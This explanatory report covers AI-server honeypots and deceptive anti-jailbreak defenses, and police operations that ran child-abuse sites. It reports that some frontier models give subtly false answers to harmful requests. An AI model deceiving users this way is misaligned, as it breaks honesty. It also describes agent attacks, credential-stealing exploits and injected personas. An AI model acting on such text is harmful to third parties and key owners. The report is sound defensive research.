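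The consequences could be worse if a visitor brings an AI agent, a program that lets a model take actions by itself. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three strangers who tried to use the company's decoys as the model behind such agents in the spring of 2026. One sent a 140,000-character prompt for Strix, an automated tool that looks for weaknesses in websites, and directed it at a French auction site. The prompt included a claim that the agent had full authorization. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was steering it. Zenity says its sensors blocked the attempt, but a capable model behind the decoy might have helped attack an unrelated business. Blocking outbound traffic would not have been enough, because such an agent can run on the visitor's own computer and needs only the model's answers.

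Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes a trade-off in designing decoys. Visitors can use a permissive decoy against others, but its operator learns very little from one that is rigid and obviously fake.

### Ollure: 19 harmful prompts in 56,063

From 29 June to 20 September 2026, Elzer and colleagues ran a low- and a medium-interaction version of Ollure in a commercial data center in Frankfurt, and the same pair on a university network. In 84 days, the four copies recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Seventy-nine percent of the interactions were only queries about what the server was and which models it had. About 4,000 were attempts to download, upload, create or delete models. The remaining 56,063 sent input to a model.

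Most of that consisted of simple requests rather than conversation. Nearly 32,000 requests were arithmetic questions, such as 7 multiplied by 8, and thousands more asked the model to repeat a number, reverse a string of letters or return a greeting. Visitors probably use such requests to check whether a model is there and roughly how good it is. Only 19 requests asked for something harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine, and the researchers describe even these as tests of the model's safeguards.

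Nineteen out of 56,063 is 0.034 percent, or about one in 2,950. The rate changes greatly with the comparison:

| Compared with | Total | Harmful prompts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the decoys recorded | 290,887 | 19 | 1 in 15,310 |
| All requests to a model | 56,063 | 19 | 1 in 2,951 |
| Requests through the chat interface | 2,841 | 15 | 1 in 189 |
| Requests for knowledge, creative writing, code or something harmful | 2,078 | 19 | 1 in 109 |

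The bottom row leaves out arithmetic, greetings and other obvious tests, so it comes closest to comparing harmful requests with ordinary ones. It still includes questions such as "What is the capital of France?", which may also have been tests. The 19 prompts contain only nine different texts, so a few people could have sent all of them.

Ollure's design probably also kept the number of harmful prompts down. Someone who wanted forbidden instructions might ask a test question first, receive a strange answer and leave. Some visitors seem to have been interested in more than arithmetic, since 501 download requests were for abliterated models and another 165 requests contained prompts for one. Elzer and colleagues found it remarkable that so few harmful prompts accompanied these requests.

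Other visitors tried to exploit the people they thought were using the server. In 27 requests, they tried to make the model ask users for a Bitcoin donation. Five requests set up a persona called Drakonchik, meant to recruit students for a "sovereign" AI project. The team also found 172 standing instructions that told the model to pretend to be a more capable one. These would suit someone reselling a cheap model under an expensive name, as some forum sellers do, although the log does not record why anyone sent them.

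### InferD: 601 theft attempts and no stolen keys

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD on a single server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71 percent of which sent only one request. The most important finding was a program for stealing credentials, which arrived in 601 requests (2.5 percent) from three addresses. The senders were targeting InferD's imitation of LiteLLM. The real LiteLLM has a feature that tests the connection to an outside tool by starting a program of the caller's choice.

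InferD stored the code without running it, so the researchers could examine it safely. On a real server, the code would have searched for about 80 named secrets, including OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and tried to get into the owner's cloud accounts. It would have sent the results back inside an ordinary-looking reply, so a security system that checked only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft. The first version came from a mobile network in Tunisia. Three days later, a larger one arrived from a hosting company's servers in Germany, with added code for Microsoft's cloud. Somebody was evidently still developing the program, but the researchers do not claim that the same person sent both versions.

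Other evidence suggests that real servers face this danger too. Wiz recorded attackers who used the same LiteLLM feature and also hid their results inside a reply. Microsoft (2026) reports a break-in at a real LiteLLM gateway that may well have started with the same weakness.

InferD also contained fake API keys as honeytokens. The operator creates a different key for each hiding place and keeps a list. When someone uses a key, the software checks it against the list to identify where they found it and records the time. Some of InferD's replies to a planted key would also have contained a unique marker. If that marker appeared in a later request, it would suggest that the visitor's own AI system had read the reply and passed it on.

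In eight weeks, nobody used a planted key and no marker came back, mainly because the team had not put any keys where thieves collect them. The credential-stealing program could not have found a key on the decoy because InferD never ran the program. Hammouchi and Lenzini add that the most sophisticated visitors may have recognized the canned replies and left. The result is therefore not evidence that thieves avoid planted keys.

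Other researchers planted keys that thieves soon tried to use. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes leaking real Amazon keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Strangers tried them after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes at the fastest, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *LLMjacking turns exposed NHI secrets into rapid AI abuse*. In a case on the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), the first use came even sooner, about ten seconds after the planted key was created.

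At that speed the visitor is almost certainly a program, but it may belong to a thief or to a researcher who collects leaked keys to warn their owners. How the key is used afterwards is stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for sending 75,000 role-play requests through a stranger's account.

### Tracing scanners to a shop

GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet, ran decoy Ollama servers from October 2025 to January 2026. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions, but 80,469 of them (88 percent) came from two addresses in eleven days. Sessions from these addresses tried to reach more than 73 models and sent harmless messages such as "hi" and "How many states are there in the United States?" GreyNoise attributes them to a professional attacker compiling a list of targets. It thinks a separate set of visitors,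 who tried to make the decoys contact outside servers, were probably security researchers or people hunting for bug rewards. Both attributions are informed guesses, based largely on the techniques used and on what GreyNoise had previously seen from the same addresses.

In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Didier Stevens (2026) reports finding the same question in his own decoy's logs. He concluded that the senders were looking for unprotected models mainly to use them, not necessarily to break into the machines.

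Zenity Labs recorded similar traffic between 22 February and 3 June 2026. Its decoys received about 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was working, from 235 addresses, and about 31,000 that read the list of models, from roughly 1,000 addresses. One machine sent "Hi" to eight models 2,619 times each. Another sent about 23,000 requests to 31 models while trying 40 keys. Together, the two sent about 44,000 requests. In the Ollure experiment, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single type of decoy, more than a fifth of everything the four copies recorded. A count of "attacks" on a decoy may therefore mostly reflect how somebody configured a few programs. The number of addresses is a better guide to the number of visitors, although one person can rent many addresses.

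Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, used its decoys to look for the business behind the scanning. The decoys recorded about 35,000 sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, connect part of this traffic to silver.inc, a website that offered access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. In their account, bots first scan the internet for open AI servers. Two to eight hours later, machines linked to silver.inc try placeholder keys on those servers and check the quality of the replies. The website then sells the access, which it advertises on Discord and Telegram.

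The decoys could record the scanning and testing but not the sales. To connect this activity with the shop, Cohen and Fogel examined the shop's website, where an administrators' page displayed the words "Hiii I'm Hecker". They also found that some of the site's technical records matched those of another online service. Their search produced an alias, but some clues are weaker than others. For example, the two sites shared Cloudflare name servers, but Cloudflare assigns the same name servers to many unrelated customers.

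The 35,000 sessions do not measure the size of the business either, because by late January 60 percent of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. Pillar and GreyNoise may also have been watching some of the same people, so adding their totals could count one operation twice. One of GreyNoise's two busiest addresses, with 30,514 sessions, belongs to a block of 256 addresses that Pillar links to silver.inc.

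An investigator could test Pillar's theory by buying access from the shop, sending an unusual phrase through it and checking whether the phrase arrived at a decoy. The test would work only if the decoy were convincing enough for the shop to sell access to it.

### What decoys measure well and badly

Decoys are good at showing how quickly scanners find an exposed server and what they look for. InferD's first visitors arrived within hours, and decoys run by different teams received the same simple test questions. But a single decoy records only some of the visitors. Of the addresses that contacted Ollure, 65 percent reached only one of its four copies and 8 percent reached all four.

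Decoy AI servers can also collect attackers' tools. Many AI agents send their full instructions with every request, so a decoy's operator may receive a complete attack kit before anyone uses it. One visitor to Zenity Labs' decoys named no target but sent the definitions of 150 tools from HexStrike, an open-source package that lets a model run hacking software.

Decoys can also reveal the theft of computing power if they are convincing enough for people to give them real work. The Raspberry Pi that Kaspersky describes recorded 175 attempts to use its supposed model in the final week alone. One visitor wanted it to process technical documentation for a microprocessor, another asked for an erotic novel, and another tried to reach Anthropic's models through it. A paying customer could have asked a commercial service to do much of this work. However, the kind of server a decoy imitates affects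 who visits it. InferD's visitors mostly requested models small enough for a home computer, but Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that a server disguised as Ollama attracts people who want such models.

Decoys are much worse at showing who the visitors are. One of the three people who tried to run agents on Zenity Labs' decoys happened to use a coding tool that included a GitHub username in its requests, but the username led only to an anonymous account.

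Visitors' intentions are no easier to establish. Zenity Labs judged its scanning traffic to be probably malicious, partly because other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. But it also looked more closely at the three visitors who tried to run agents because their addresses had not been flagged. It is inconsistent to count both a bad reputation and the lack of one against a visitor. Scanners get flagged because they are noisy, so a person who quietly uses one model without permission may never be flagged.

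Decoys are least useful for measuring harmful prompts, which are probably what an AI provider would most like to count. Ollure recorded 19 harmful prompts, and Permiso's working key attracted tens of thousands of sexual conversations, almost all from one reseller's customers. Neither figure shows how often people in general misuse AI. A provider can learn more about that from its own logs or from bait inside a chatbot that people already use.

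### The ethics of waiting and the ethics of advertising

Hammouchi and Lenzini give three conditions for an ethical decoy. The operator must not attack third parties, entrap people who would not otherwise act, or let others relay traffic through the decoy. They argue that InferD meets all three "structurally rather than by policy", because it accepts only incoming connections, scripts every response and blocks outbound traffic.

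This is convincing for attacks and relaying, but none of those features affects whether a visitor would have acted anyway. InferD avoids entrapment because nobody advertised it. People who find an unadvertised server have usually scanned the internet or used a list from someone who did, so they would probably have found another server if this one had not existed.

Advertising a decoy may attract people who would never have looked for an open server, even though the decoy still attacks nobody and relays nothing. Suppose an investigator posts its address in a Telegram group with the words "free uncensored model, no logs". If the group already trades stolen keys, one more offer probably changes little. In a general forum about AI art, the same message would bring in curious people, and the log would mix them with thieves. An advertisement that promised help with ransomware would also suggest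 the crime. Police who advertise a decoy service face the same problem. The operator therefore needs to know something about the audience beforehand, because the operator cannot tell from the log what visitors would have done without the invitation.

Advertising also weakens Hammouchi and Lenzini's argument that the deception is proportionate because it can harm only people who are already scanning or gaining unauthorized access. People who accept an invitation are not obviously unauthorized, and if they believe the promise that nothing is logged, they may reveal things about themselves that a scanner never would.

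Planted keys are easier to defend. Leaving a key in a public file doesn't invite anyone to use it, and whoever does ought to know that it belongs to someone else. Hammouchi and Lenzini propose planting keys where harvesting programs are known to operate, which fits their conditions as long as the keys give access to nothing. Permiso's key gave access to a real model, and for two days a reseller's customers received their replies through Permiso's account, which comes close to the relaying that the conditions forbid. Permiso's experiment was also the only one of these to record, at scale, what people do with working stolen access.

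## Bait inside a provider's own chatbot

Several research teams have proposed what they call honeypots, in which a live model deceives suspected abusers instead of refusing them. Unlike a decoy server, which has no customers to mislead, a provider's own chatbot is used almost entirely by customers with ordinary requests, so this approach risks deceiving them too.

They argue mainly that a refusal helps the attacker, who learns that the wording failed, changes it and tries again. Some programs now do this automatically. Other attackers start with harmless questions and approach the forbidden one over several messages, so no single message looks alarming. A deceptive reply gives attackers no useful feedback and may encourage them to reveal what they want.

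### Follow-up questions that test intent

Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, add two parts to an existing chatbot. A filter rewrites anything in the chatbot's answer that a person could use to do harm, leaving text that is on topic but contains no usable steps. A "bait model", a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, then adds a follow-up question. To choose one, the system assigns the request to one of thirteen sensitive topics and one of six stages of activity, such as creating something or spreading it. Someone who asks about the history of a poison might get a question about whether they are more interested in how people made it or how doctors detected it. Another model judges the replies, and a user who keeps choosing the more dangerous direction gradually supplies evidence of intent. (Whether such a question could amount to entrapment is a separate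 legal matter.)

The team tested the system on MHJ, a collection of multi-turn jailbreak conversations, using an automated attack called ActorAttack. GPT-4o's own safeguards stopped 19.96 percent of the attacks, and the full system stopped 98.05 percent. But MHJ contains no innocent conversations, so a program that treated every user as an attacker would have scored 100 percent. The test provides no evidence for the team's claim that the system preserves the experience of ordinary users. Wu and colleagues call their manuscript "a very simple preprint" and promise fuller experiments.

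The team also scored the bait. Their A-score runs from 0, when the user clearly follows the bait, to 1, when the user ignores or suspects it. Their F-score runs from 0 for harmless content to 1 for a usable recipe. The averages, 0.0818 and 0.0750, were good, but the attacker was a program, and a wary person might not have taken the bait so readily. The formula for combining the scores, 2AF/(A + F), is also flawed because it gives the best possible score, 0, when every attacker follows the bait (A = 0), even if the bait contains a complete recipe (F = 1).

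### Delay and misdirection

HoneyTrap gives suspected attackers replies meant to waste their time. In the design that Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *HoneyTrap*, four AI agents share the work:

- The Threat Interceptor pauses and then gives a vague reply.
- The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding answers to convince the attacker that the jailbreak has almost worked.
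- The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and classifies the attacker's tactics.
- The System Harmonizer reads the other agents' output and adjusts the strength of the response.

If the system judges a request harmless, it answers normally.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns and compared HoneyTrap with four other defenses. All the models they used are now several generations old.

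| Model | Successful attacks, best rival defense | Successful attacks, HoneyTrap | "Misled" attackers, best rival defense | "Misled" attackers, HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.4% | 6.4% | 24.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 22.2% | 14.0% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.4% | 9.4% | 32.0% | 67.0% |

A judge model rated each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation scored at least 4, and an attacker counted as misled if any reply scored exactly 2. The second measure depends only on the text of the replies, so the experiment does not show that HoneyTrap would fool a person.

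HoneyTrap also made attackers use 57.1 percent more tokens than rival defenses did after twenty turns on GPT-4. The team counts this as a cost to the attacker. However, the provider has to generate the extra replies, and if the attacker is using a stolen API key, the key's owner pays for them.

To check the effect on ordinary users, the team ran 100 innocent conversations on subjects like mathematics, coding and writing. Average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.06 to 8.39, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that HoneyTrap doesn't harm normal use, but they don't report scores for the same models without it or how many innocent conversations triggered the deception.

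Harmless conversations that resemble attacks would be a harder test. In one of the team's examples, a user asks about holding politicians accountable, then about substance abuse among leaders, and then about historical leaders whose impairments affected major decisions. HoneyTrap's estimate that the user is malicious rises from 0.09 to 0.34 to 0.55. The user in the example is working toward a defamatory article about a president, but a history student could send the same three messages.

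*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design, ProAct, which replaces refusals with fake successes. A second model writes text that looks like forbidden material but is harmless, sometimes hidden in Morse code or emoji. An automated attack that mistakes this text for a success stops searching. The results varied widely. ProAct reduced one attack's success rate on a small Qwen model from 94 percent to zero, but reduced a stronger attack's rate on the same model, tested with a different set of requests, only from 97 to 78 percent.

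### True but useless facts for people who copy models

A knowledge honeypot targets people who copy a model by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) describe a version called Knowledge Trap. For each subject, they prepared 1,500 facts that are correct but do nothing to improve a copied model, such as details of obsolete medical theories. Each fact mentions three others. When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence about one of these facts to its normal answer. A copying program that bases its next question on names in the last answer will ask about that fact, and the reply will lead it to other prepared facts.

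Dai and Dong tested this defense with GPT-4.1 as the victim and a small Llama model as the copy, allowing the attacker 500 questions. On one set of medical exam questions, the copy matched GPT-4.1's answers 62.3 percent of the time without the defense and 54.1 percent with it. Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, the defense lowered average agreement from 44.0 to 37.8 percent, which makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

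The defense is much weaker against attackers who adapt. When the attacker also disguised its questions and split them across twenty sessions, agreement fell by only 1.1 points. It fell by about 0.9 points for attackers who asked ordinary-looking questions without following up on the answers. The operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba already spread their requests over thousands of accounts, so a defense that examines one session at a time would probably do little against them.

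Dai and Dong report that their detector flagged none of 8,242 innocent questions, but its scoring rules guaranteed that result. It gives every question 0.20 points, adds 0.15 if the question is at least eight tokens long and another 0.15 if it contains a word such as "define" or "explain", and adds up to 0.35 as the session continues. The bait starts above 0.60, and a single question can score only about 0.50, so none of the 8,242 could have triggered it. The team also simulated 500 innocent sessions of 50 questions each, where the maximum possible score was 0.57. A student who kept asking long questions containing "explain" would cross the threshold at about the 72nd question. At lower thresholds, the detector flagged 1.3 or 4.2 percent of the simulated sessions. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since the reported average for attackers is 0.86 and the maximum possible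 score is 0.85.

This is the least deceptive design because the prepared facts are true, but the added sentences may not be. One template includes the claim that the mechanism under discussion "shares similarities with" the prepared fact. The system doesn't choose the fact for its relevance to the question, so a medical student who believed the claim could learn a connection that doesn't exist.

### What providers are known to do

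There is no public evidence that any provider uses these designs on real users. The closest known case is code that Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. The developer alex000kim (2026) examined the code and found an option to insert descriptions of fake tools into the model's instructions, to spoil the data of anyone recording the traffic to train a rival model. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in *Inside Claude Code*, confirmed that the leak was genuine. But Anthropic could switch the option on or off remotely, so the code does not show whether it was ever active for customers. The option also targeted copying rather than jailbreaks.

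OpenAI's documented safeguards are visible to the user. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes how, when a request looked like hacking, Codex, the company's programming tool, sent it to a less capable model and displayed a notice. For the newer GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that a flagged user may choose to retry with a weaker model and that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who use the API get an error code instead and can appeal if they lose access.

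Some models may already deceive users even though no provider chose to make them do so. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that certain advanced models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong. The researchers found no apparent cause, and the tendency varied unpredictably even within a model family.

### One million conversations

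Designers of deceptive defenses argue that ordinary users are protected because only suspicious requests receive deceptive answers. Zhao and colleagues, for example, argue that ProAct cannot make a model less useful because it acts only when the model has detected a malicious request. The strength of this argument depends on how many suspicious requests are innocent.

Suppose 100 of one million conversations are malicious. A detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The provider then uses bait on everyone flagged, which "confirms" 80 percent of the malicious users and 2 percent of the innocent ones. These figures are invented, but a detector this accurate would be good.

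| Stage | Malicious | Innocent | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by the bait | 76 | about 200 | about 28% |

Of the 10,094 people who would meet the bait, 9,999 would be innocent, or about 105 for every attacker, even though the designers are right that 99 percent of innocent users would never meet it. For the bait to reach as many attackers as innocent people, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 10,500.

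Waiting for the bait's result, instead of closing every flagged account, would still cut the number of people wrongly punished from 9,999 to about 200, but the provider would miss 24 of the 100 attackers. Even after both stages, nearly three in four of the people it accused would be innocent, so the result could justify a human review but hardly an automatic ban.

None of these studies measured the 2 percent figure, and it may be too low. Crime novelists and security researchers are more likely than most people to trigger the detector, and their interest in the subject also makes them more likely to take the bait. If 20 percent of the wrongly flagged users took it, the accused would include about 2,000 innocent people and still only 76 attackers.

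### What a false answer costs

The harm to the 9,999 depends on what the bait contains. A clarifying question takes them a few seconds to answer, and many would welcome it. Misleading answers would do more harm, because the provider would have to give them to everyone flagged before it knew who was malicious.

Wu and colleagues' thirteen sensitive topics include health and legal advice, which people may act on. A nurse who asks how much of a drug is fatal may be trying to prevent an overdose. If the chatbot refuses, she knows to look elsewhere, but if it gives a vague answer that seems complete, she may stop looking. A programmer who asks how an attack works in order to fix a weakness could receive a plausible but useless explanation and leave the weakness in place.

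Deception also hides the provider's mistakes. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that the company's safeguards may affect developers and security professionals while it adjusts its detectors. Vaughan points to dozens of complaints from Codex users who believed their work had been wrongly flagged. They could complain because OpenAI had shown them a notice. A user who receives a convincing false answer won't know to complain, and the provider may take the lack of complaints as proof that its detector works.

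If the practice became known, other customers would have reason to doubt the chatbot's answers on any sensitive subject. Attackers would adapt more easily, since they can run the code they receive or ask another model the same question. People who trust the provider are the most likely to believe a false answer. Safety testers could also mistake a fake dangerous answer for a real one and misjudge the model.

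### The duty not to deceive customers

Consumer law generally forbids companies to mislead their customers and has no general exception for customers a company suspects of misuse. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Whether a paid chatbot is trying to answer correctly would seem to matter a great deal. A practice can also be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A provider could argue that preventing serious crime is such a benefit, but users can hardly avoid injury from an answer they don't know is false.

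The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading consumers in ways likely to change their decisions about a purchase, including whether to keep a subscription. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, but that rule does not require a warning that a particular answer is bait. The Act also bans purposefully deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A vague reply about computer security would rarely meet that test, but a false answer about a drug dose might.

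Providers could reduce the legal risk by telling customers in advance that they may withhold or alter answers when they suspect misuse. A sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough, particularly if the company advertises its chatbot as reliable, but a clear warning would alert attackers. The question-asking part of Wu and colleagues' design needs much less secrecy, because a chatbot can openly ask why someone wants dangerous information and refuse if the reply is alarming, without giving anyone a false answer.

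## When police take over or run the service

A provider that deceives suspected abusers risks deceiving honest customers too. Police who take over a criminal website mostly avoid that problem, since few people visit one by accident. However, users keep committing crimes on the site while the police run it. No well-documented case exists of police secretly running an AI service. The closest precedents are two abuse forums, an abuse network on Telegram, a drug market, a phone company and some fake websites selling cyberattacks.

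### Playpen: two weeks on an FBI server

Playpen was a forum for trading CSAM on Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses by passing their traffic through a chain of other computers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to Prison for Engaging in a Child Exploitation Enterprise*, Steven Chase created the site in August 2014 and it gained more than 150,000 members. Law & Crime reports that Chase accidentally revealed the server's real address in December 2014, and that a foreign investigator noticed and told the FBI.

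The FBI copied the Playpen server in January 2015 and arrested Chase on 19 February. Agents moved a copy to a government server in Virginia and ran the site from 20 February to 4 March instead of closing it. Saris (2016), a federal trial judge, describes those two weeks in detail in *United States v. Anzalone*.

Playpen held few files itself. Members posted links to files on other sites, along with the passwords and usually some preview images, and most of these links still worked while the FBI ran the site. Visitors clicked on 67,000 different links in those two weeks. About 26,000 led to single images, most of them illegal, and the rest to encrypted collections. Members also posted 13,000 new links. They had posted about 110,000 in the six months before the takeover, so the weekly rate under the FBI was roughly one and a half times the earlier average.

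Saris concluded that traffic had not appreciably increased after the FBI took control. One user, Vincent Anzalone, had argued that the government must have attracted extra visitors, because the weekly average was 11,000 before the takeover and 50,000 after it. But the 11,000 average included the quiet months after the launch, and more than 49,000 people a week were already logging in during the first half of February, before the takeover.

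The agents posted no illegal images or links themselves, but they restored a file-hosting feature that had been down when they seized the site. They closed a section called Producer's Pen, which encouraged members to make new material, but an agent posing as the administrator then told members that it would soon return. Although it never did, Saris called the message "troubling", given the section's purpose.

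FBI staff read the posts and private messages and alerted local offices when a child seemed to be in immediate danger. They also catalogued about 57,000 images and 400 videos, most of them illegal, which investigators could compare with databases of known victims.

By May 2017, the Department of Justice counted at least 350 arrests in the United States. Prosecutors had charged 25 producers of abuse material and 51 alleged hands-on abusers, and investigators had identified or rescued 55 American children. For the international investigation, the department counted at least 520 arrests and 186 children. Law & Crime gives higher FBI figures from about the same time, 548 arrests and 296 children, but the two agencies may have counted on different dates. Chase received 30 years in prison, and the two men who helped him run the site each received 20.

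### The warrant to hack Playpen's visitors

The FBI could not identify visitors just by controlling the server, because the server received only the address of the last Tor computer in each visitor's chain. The FBI therefore used what it called a Network Investigative Technique, which Newsom (2019), in *United States v. Taylor*, calls "government-created malware". It reached a visitor's computer along with content from the site, and made the computer send back its real internet address, its name and a few other identifiers. Agents then asked the internet provider who was using that address and obtained a second warrant to search that person's home.

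A magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Virginia approved the hacking. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure mostly limited such judges to searches in their own district, but Playpen's visitors could be anywhere. The government later argued that the malware was a "tracking device", which the rule allows police to install in one district and follow into another. Judge Newsom, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, rejected this because a tracker on a car shows where the car is but not who owns it, while the malware identified a computer without showing its location. He held that the magistrate judge had exceeded the powers Congress gave her, so the warrant was void from the start and the searches were unconstitutional.

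The two defendants, James Taylor and Steven Smith, still lost. American courts exclude illegally obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and they make an exception for officers who reasonably rely on a warrant that later proves invalid. Newsom found that the FBI had disclosed how the search would work and left the legal question to the judge who issued the warrant. The dissenting judge thought the FBI had misled her. The application form placed the property to be searched in Virginia, and the words "wherever located" did not appear until page 29 of a 31-page affidavit. Newsom agreed the application was far from perfect but saw no deceit.

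The Eleventh Circuit was the eleventh federal appeals court to consider this warrant, and all eleven allowed the evidence. Some trial judges had excluded it, but the First Circuit noted in *United States v. Levin* (2017) that the Eighth Circuit had already reversed one such decision.

The rule changed in December 2016, and Rule 41(b)(6) now lets a magistrate judge approve a remote search outside the judge's own district if technology has concealed the computer's location. The judge must sit in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred. In Newsom's view, the change left less reason to deter such searches but also confirmed that the old rule had not allowed them. Police who seized an AI service on Tor today could openly ask for the kind of warrant that the FBI had no authority to obtain in 2015.

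### A prosecution dropped to protect the software

The software caused the government more trouble than the void warrant did. Police arrested Jay Michaud, a school employee in Vancouver, Washington, in July 2015, and he asked to examine the code that had identified him. A defendant might want to check whether the software collected more than the warrant allowed, or whether it could have left a computer open to someone else. The FBI refused. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser is the basis for Tor's browser, supported Michaud because it could not fix a weakness that the FBI kept secret.

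The Register (2016) reported in May that Judge Robert Bryan had decided the defense lawyers had a right to see the exploit. The government then classified the source code, according to Infowarrior's *To keep Tor hack source code secret, DOJ dismisses child porn case*. In March 2017, prosecutors told the court that they had to choose between revealing the code and abandoning the case. They wrote that "Disclosure is not currently an option," as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *US DoJ drops child porn case to avoid disclosing Tor exploit* (2017). The court dismissed the charges, according to Associated Press' *Child porn case dropped as US refuses to show software code*.

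TechCentral.ie counted at least 137 Playpen cases across the country, so the government gave up very little overall. But police who keep a method secret can lose a case even when the evidence looks strong, and they cannot know in advance which judge will insist on seeing the method.

### Close to the line

Other Playpen users argued that the FBI's conduct was so shocking that the courts should throw out the charges. This defense, called outrageous government conduct, differs from entrapment because it concerns how the police behaved rather than whether they induced the defendant to commit the crime.

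Anzalone had spent twelve hours logged in to Playpen while the FBI ran it, and he admitted downloading child abuse images for years. His lawyers said the government had distributed abuse images to huge numbers of people and lost control of the images. They said the FBI could instead have replaced the pictures of real children with legal or computer-generated ones, or sent visitors to a copy of the site without illegal content.

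Saris rejected the argument in 2016. The First Circuit also rejected it in 2019, but wrote that the FBI's strategy "falls close to the line". The appeals court accepted an agent's opinion that disabling parts of the site would have alerted its members. It also gave weight to Anzalone's choice to join the site and download from it, and to the identification or rescue of 49 children by October 2016. This defense had never succeeded in the First Circuit.

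The Fifth Circuit went further, ruling that a defendant who willingly took part in the crime could not use the defense at all, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Pawlak* (2019). The Ninth Circuit (2020) rejected the same claim. Chase's lawyer, Adolf, also raised it in *Motion to Dismiss for Outrageous Government Conduct*, but a jury later convicted Chase. The *Opening Brief* (2017) for another user, Tippens, described the FBI's operation as the "global distribution of child pornography".

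These rulings give little guidance on whether the FBI treated the children in the pictures fairly, because the legal test is whether prosecuting the defendant is fundamentally unfair, and the children were not parties to the cases.

### Childs Play: eleven months as WarHead

On another forum, Childs Play, the police stayed far longer and posted abuse images themselves. Benjamin Faulkner, a Canadian who called himself WarHead, opened this Tor site in April 2016. DW's *Norway paper* (2017) reports that police had already identified him because he had asked a technical forum for help with code from an earlier abuse site. In October 2016, US agents arrested him in Virginia with Patrick Falte, the earlier site's other administrator. The two had met there to abuse a four-year-old girl.

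The men gave up their access to Childs Play, and the US Department of Homeland Security passed it to Task Force Argos, a unit of the Queensland police in Australia. Argos could legally commit offenses that most Western police forces could not. Bleakley, in *The Police Journal*, attributes the unit's success largely to these "relatively loose restrictions", but acknowledges concerns about how it collects evidence.

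Argos ran Childs Play from a server in Sydney until 13 September 2017. Officers read its communications, altered its code to unmask users and wrote posts as WarHead. According to the Norwegian newspaper VG, the real WarHead had promised members a monthly message containing an abuse image, so a missed message would have warned them that something was wrong. Argos continued the monthly messages. VG reports in *Avsløringen av verdens største overgrepsforum* (Høydal, Stangvik and Hansen, 2018) that it gave a police source a list of the images Argos had shared, and that the source judged nearly all of them illegal under Norwegian law.

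The site also kept growing. It had more than a million registered accounts by the end, though one person can open many. Høydal and colleagues write that police took over a rising forum and built it into the largest of its kind. So Argos could not argue, as the FBI had, that its site was no busier than before.

Police told VG that the operation had led to rescues and arrests. Canadian police had rescued more than a dozen children and referred 100 cases to other countries. Argos had a list of 60 to 90 main targets, and police in an unnamed country planned to arrest nearly 900 people. Most of these figures describe plans or referrals rather than results. Faulkner and Falte received life sentences for the abuse in Virginia, which US agents had discovered before Argos took over the site.

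VG exposed the operation by accident while trying to find WarHead. In January 2017, VG's programmer, Einar Stangvik, discovered that a certain request made the forum reveal its server's location. The hosting company's records showed that a "James Morgan" had rented the server in 2014. An employee who thought the customer's identity document looked "sketchy" had phoned the Queensland police, who confirmed that the project was theirs. The employee then recorded an Argos detective's name and phone number in the customer file. A criminal with Stangvik's skills and a contact at the company could have found this out too.

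The reporters agreed not to publish until the site closed, in return for information about the operation. Eight months later, Argos shut the site without telling them and asked them to keep waiting until a trial in Tennessee was over. VG published in October 2017, after removing two details at the detectives' request.

Controlling the site did not ensure that police found everyone on it. The reporters noticed a Norwegian member who boasted of abusing a child in his family. They worked out his name from his username and other public information, and told the Norwegian police in December 2016, two months after Argos took over the site. Police arrested him, and the child is now safe. After VG published its story, Norway's national criminal investigation unit asked Argos about Norwegian members, and Argos replied that it had found none.

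### The Italian officer who became a co-administrator

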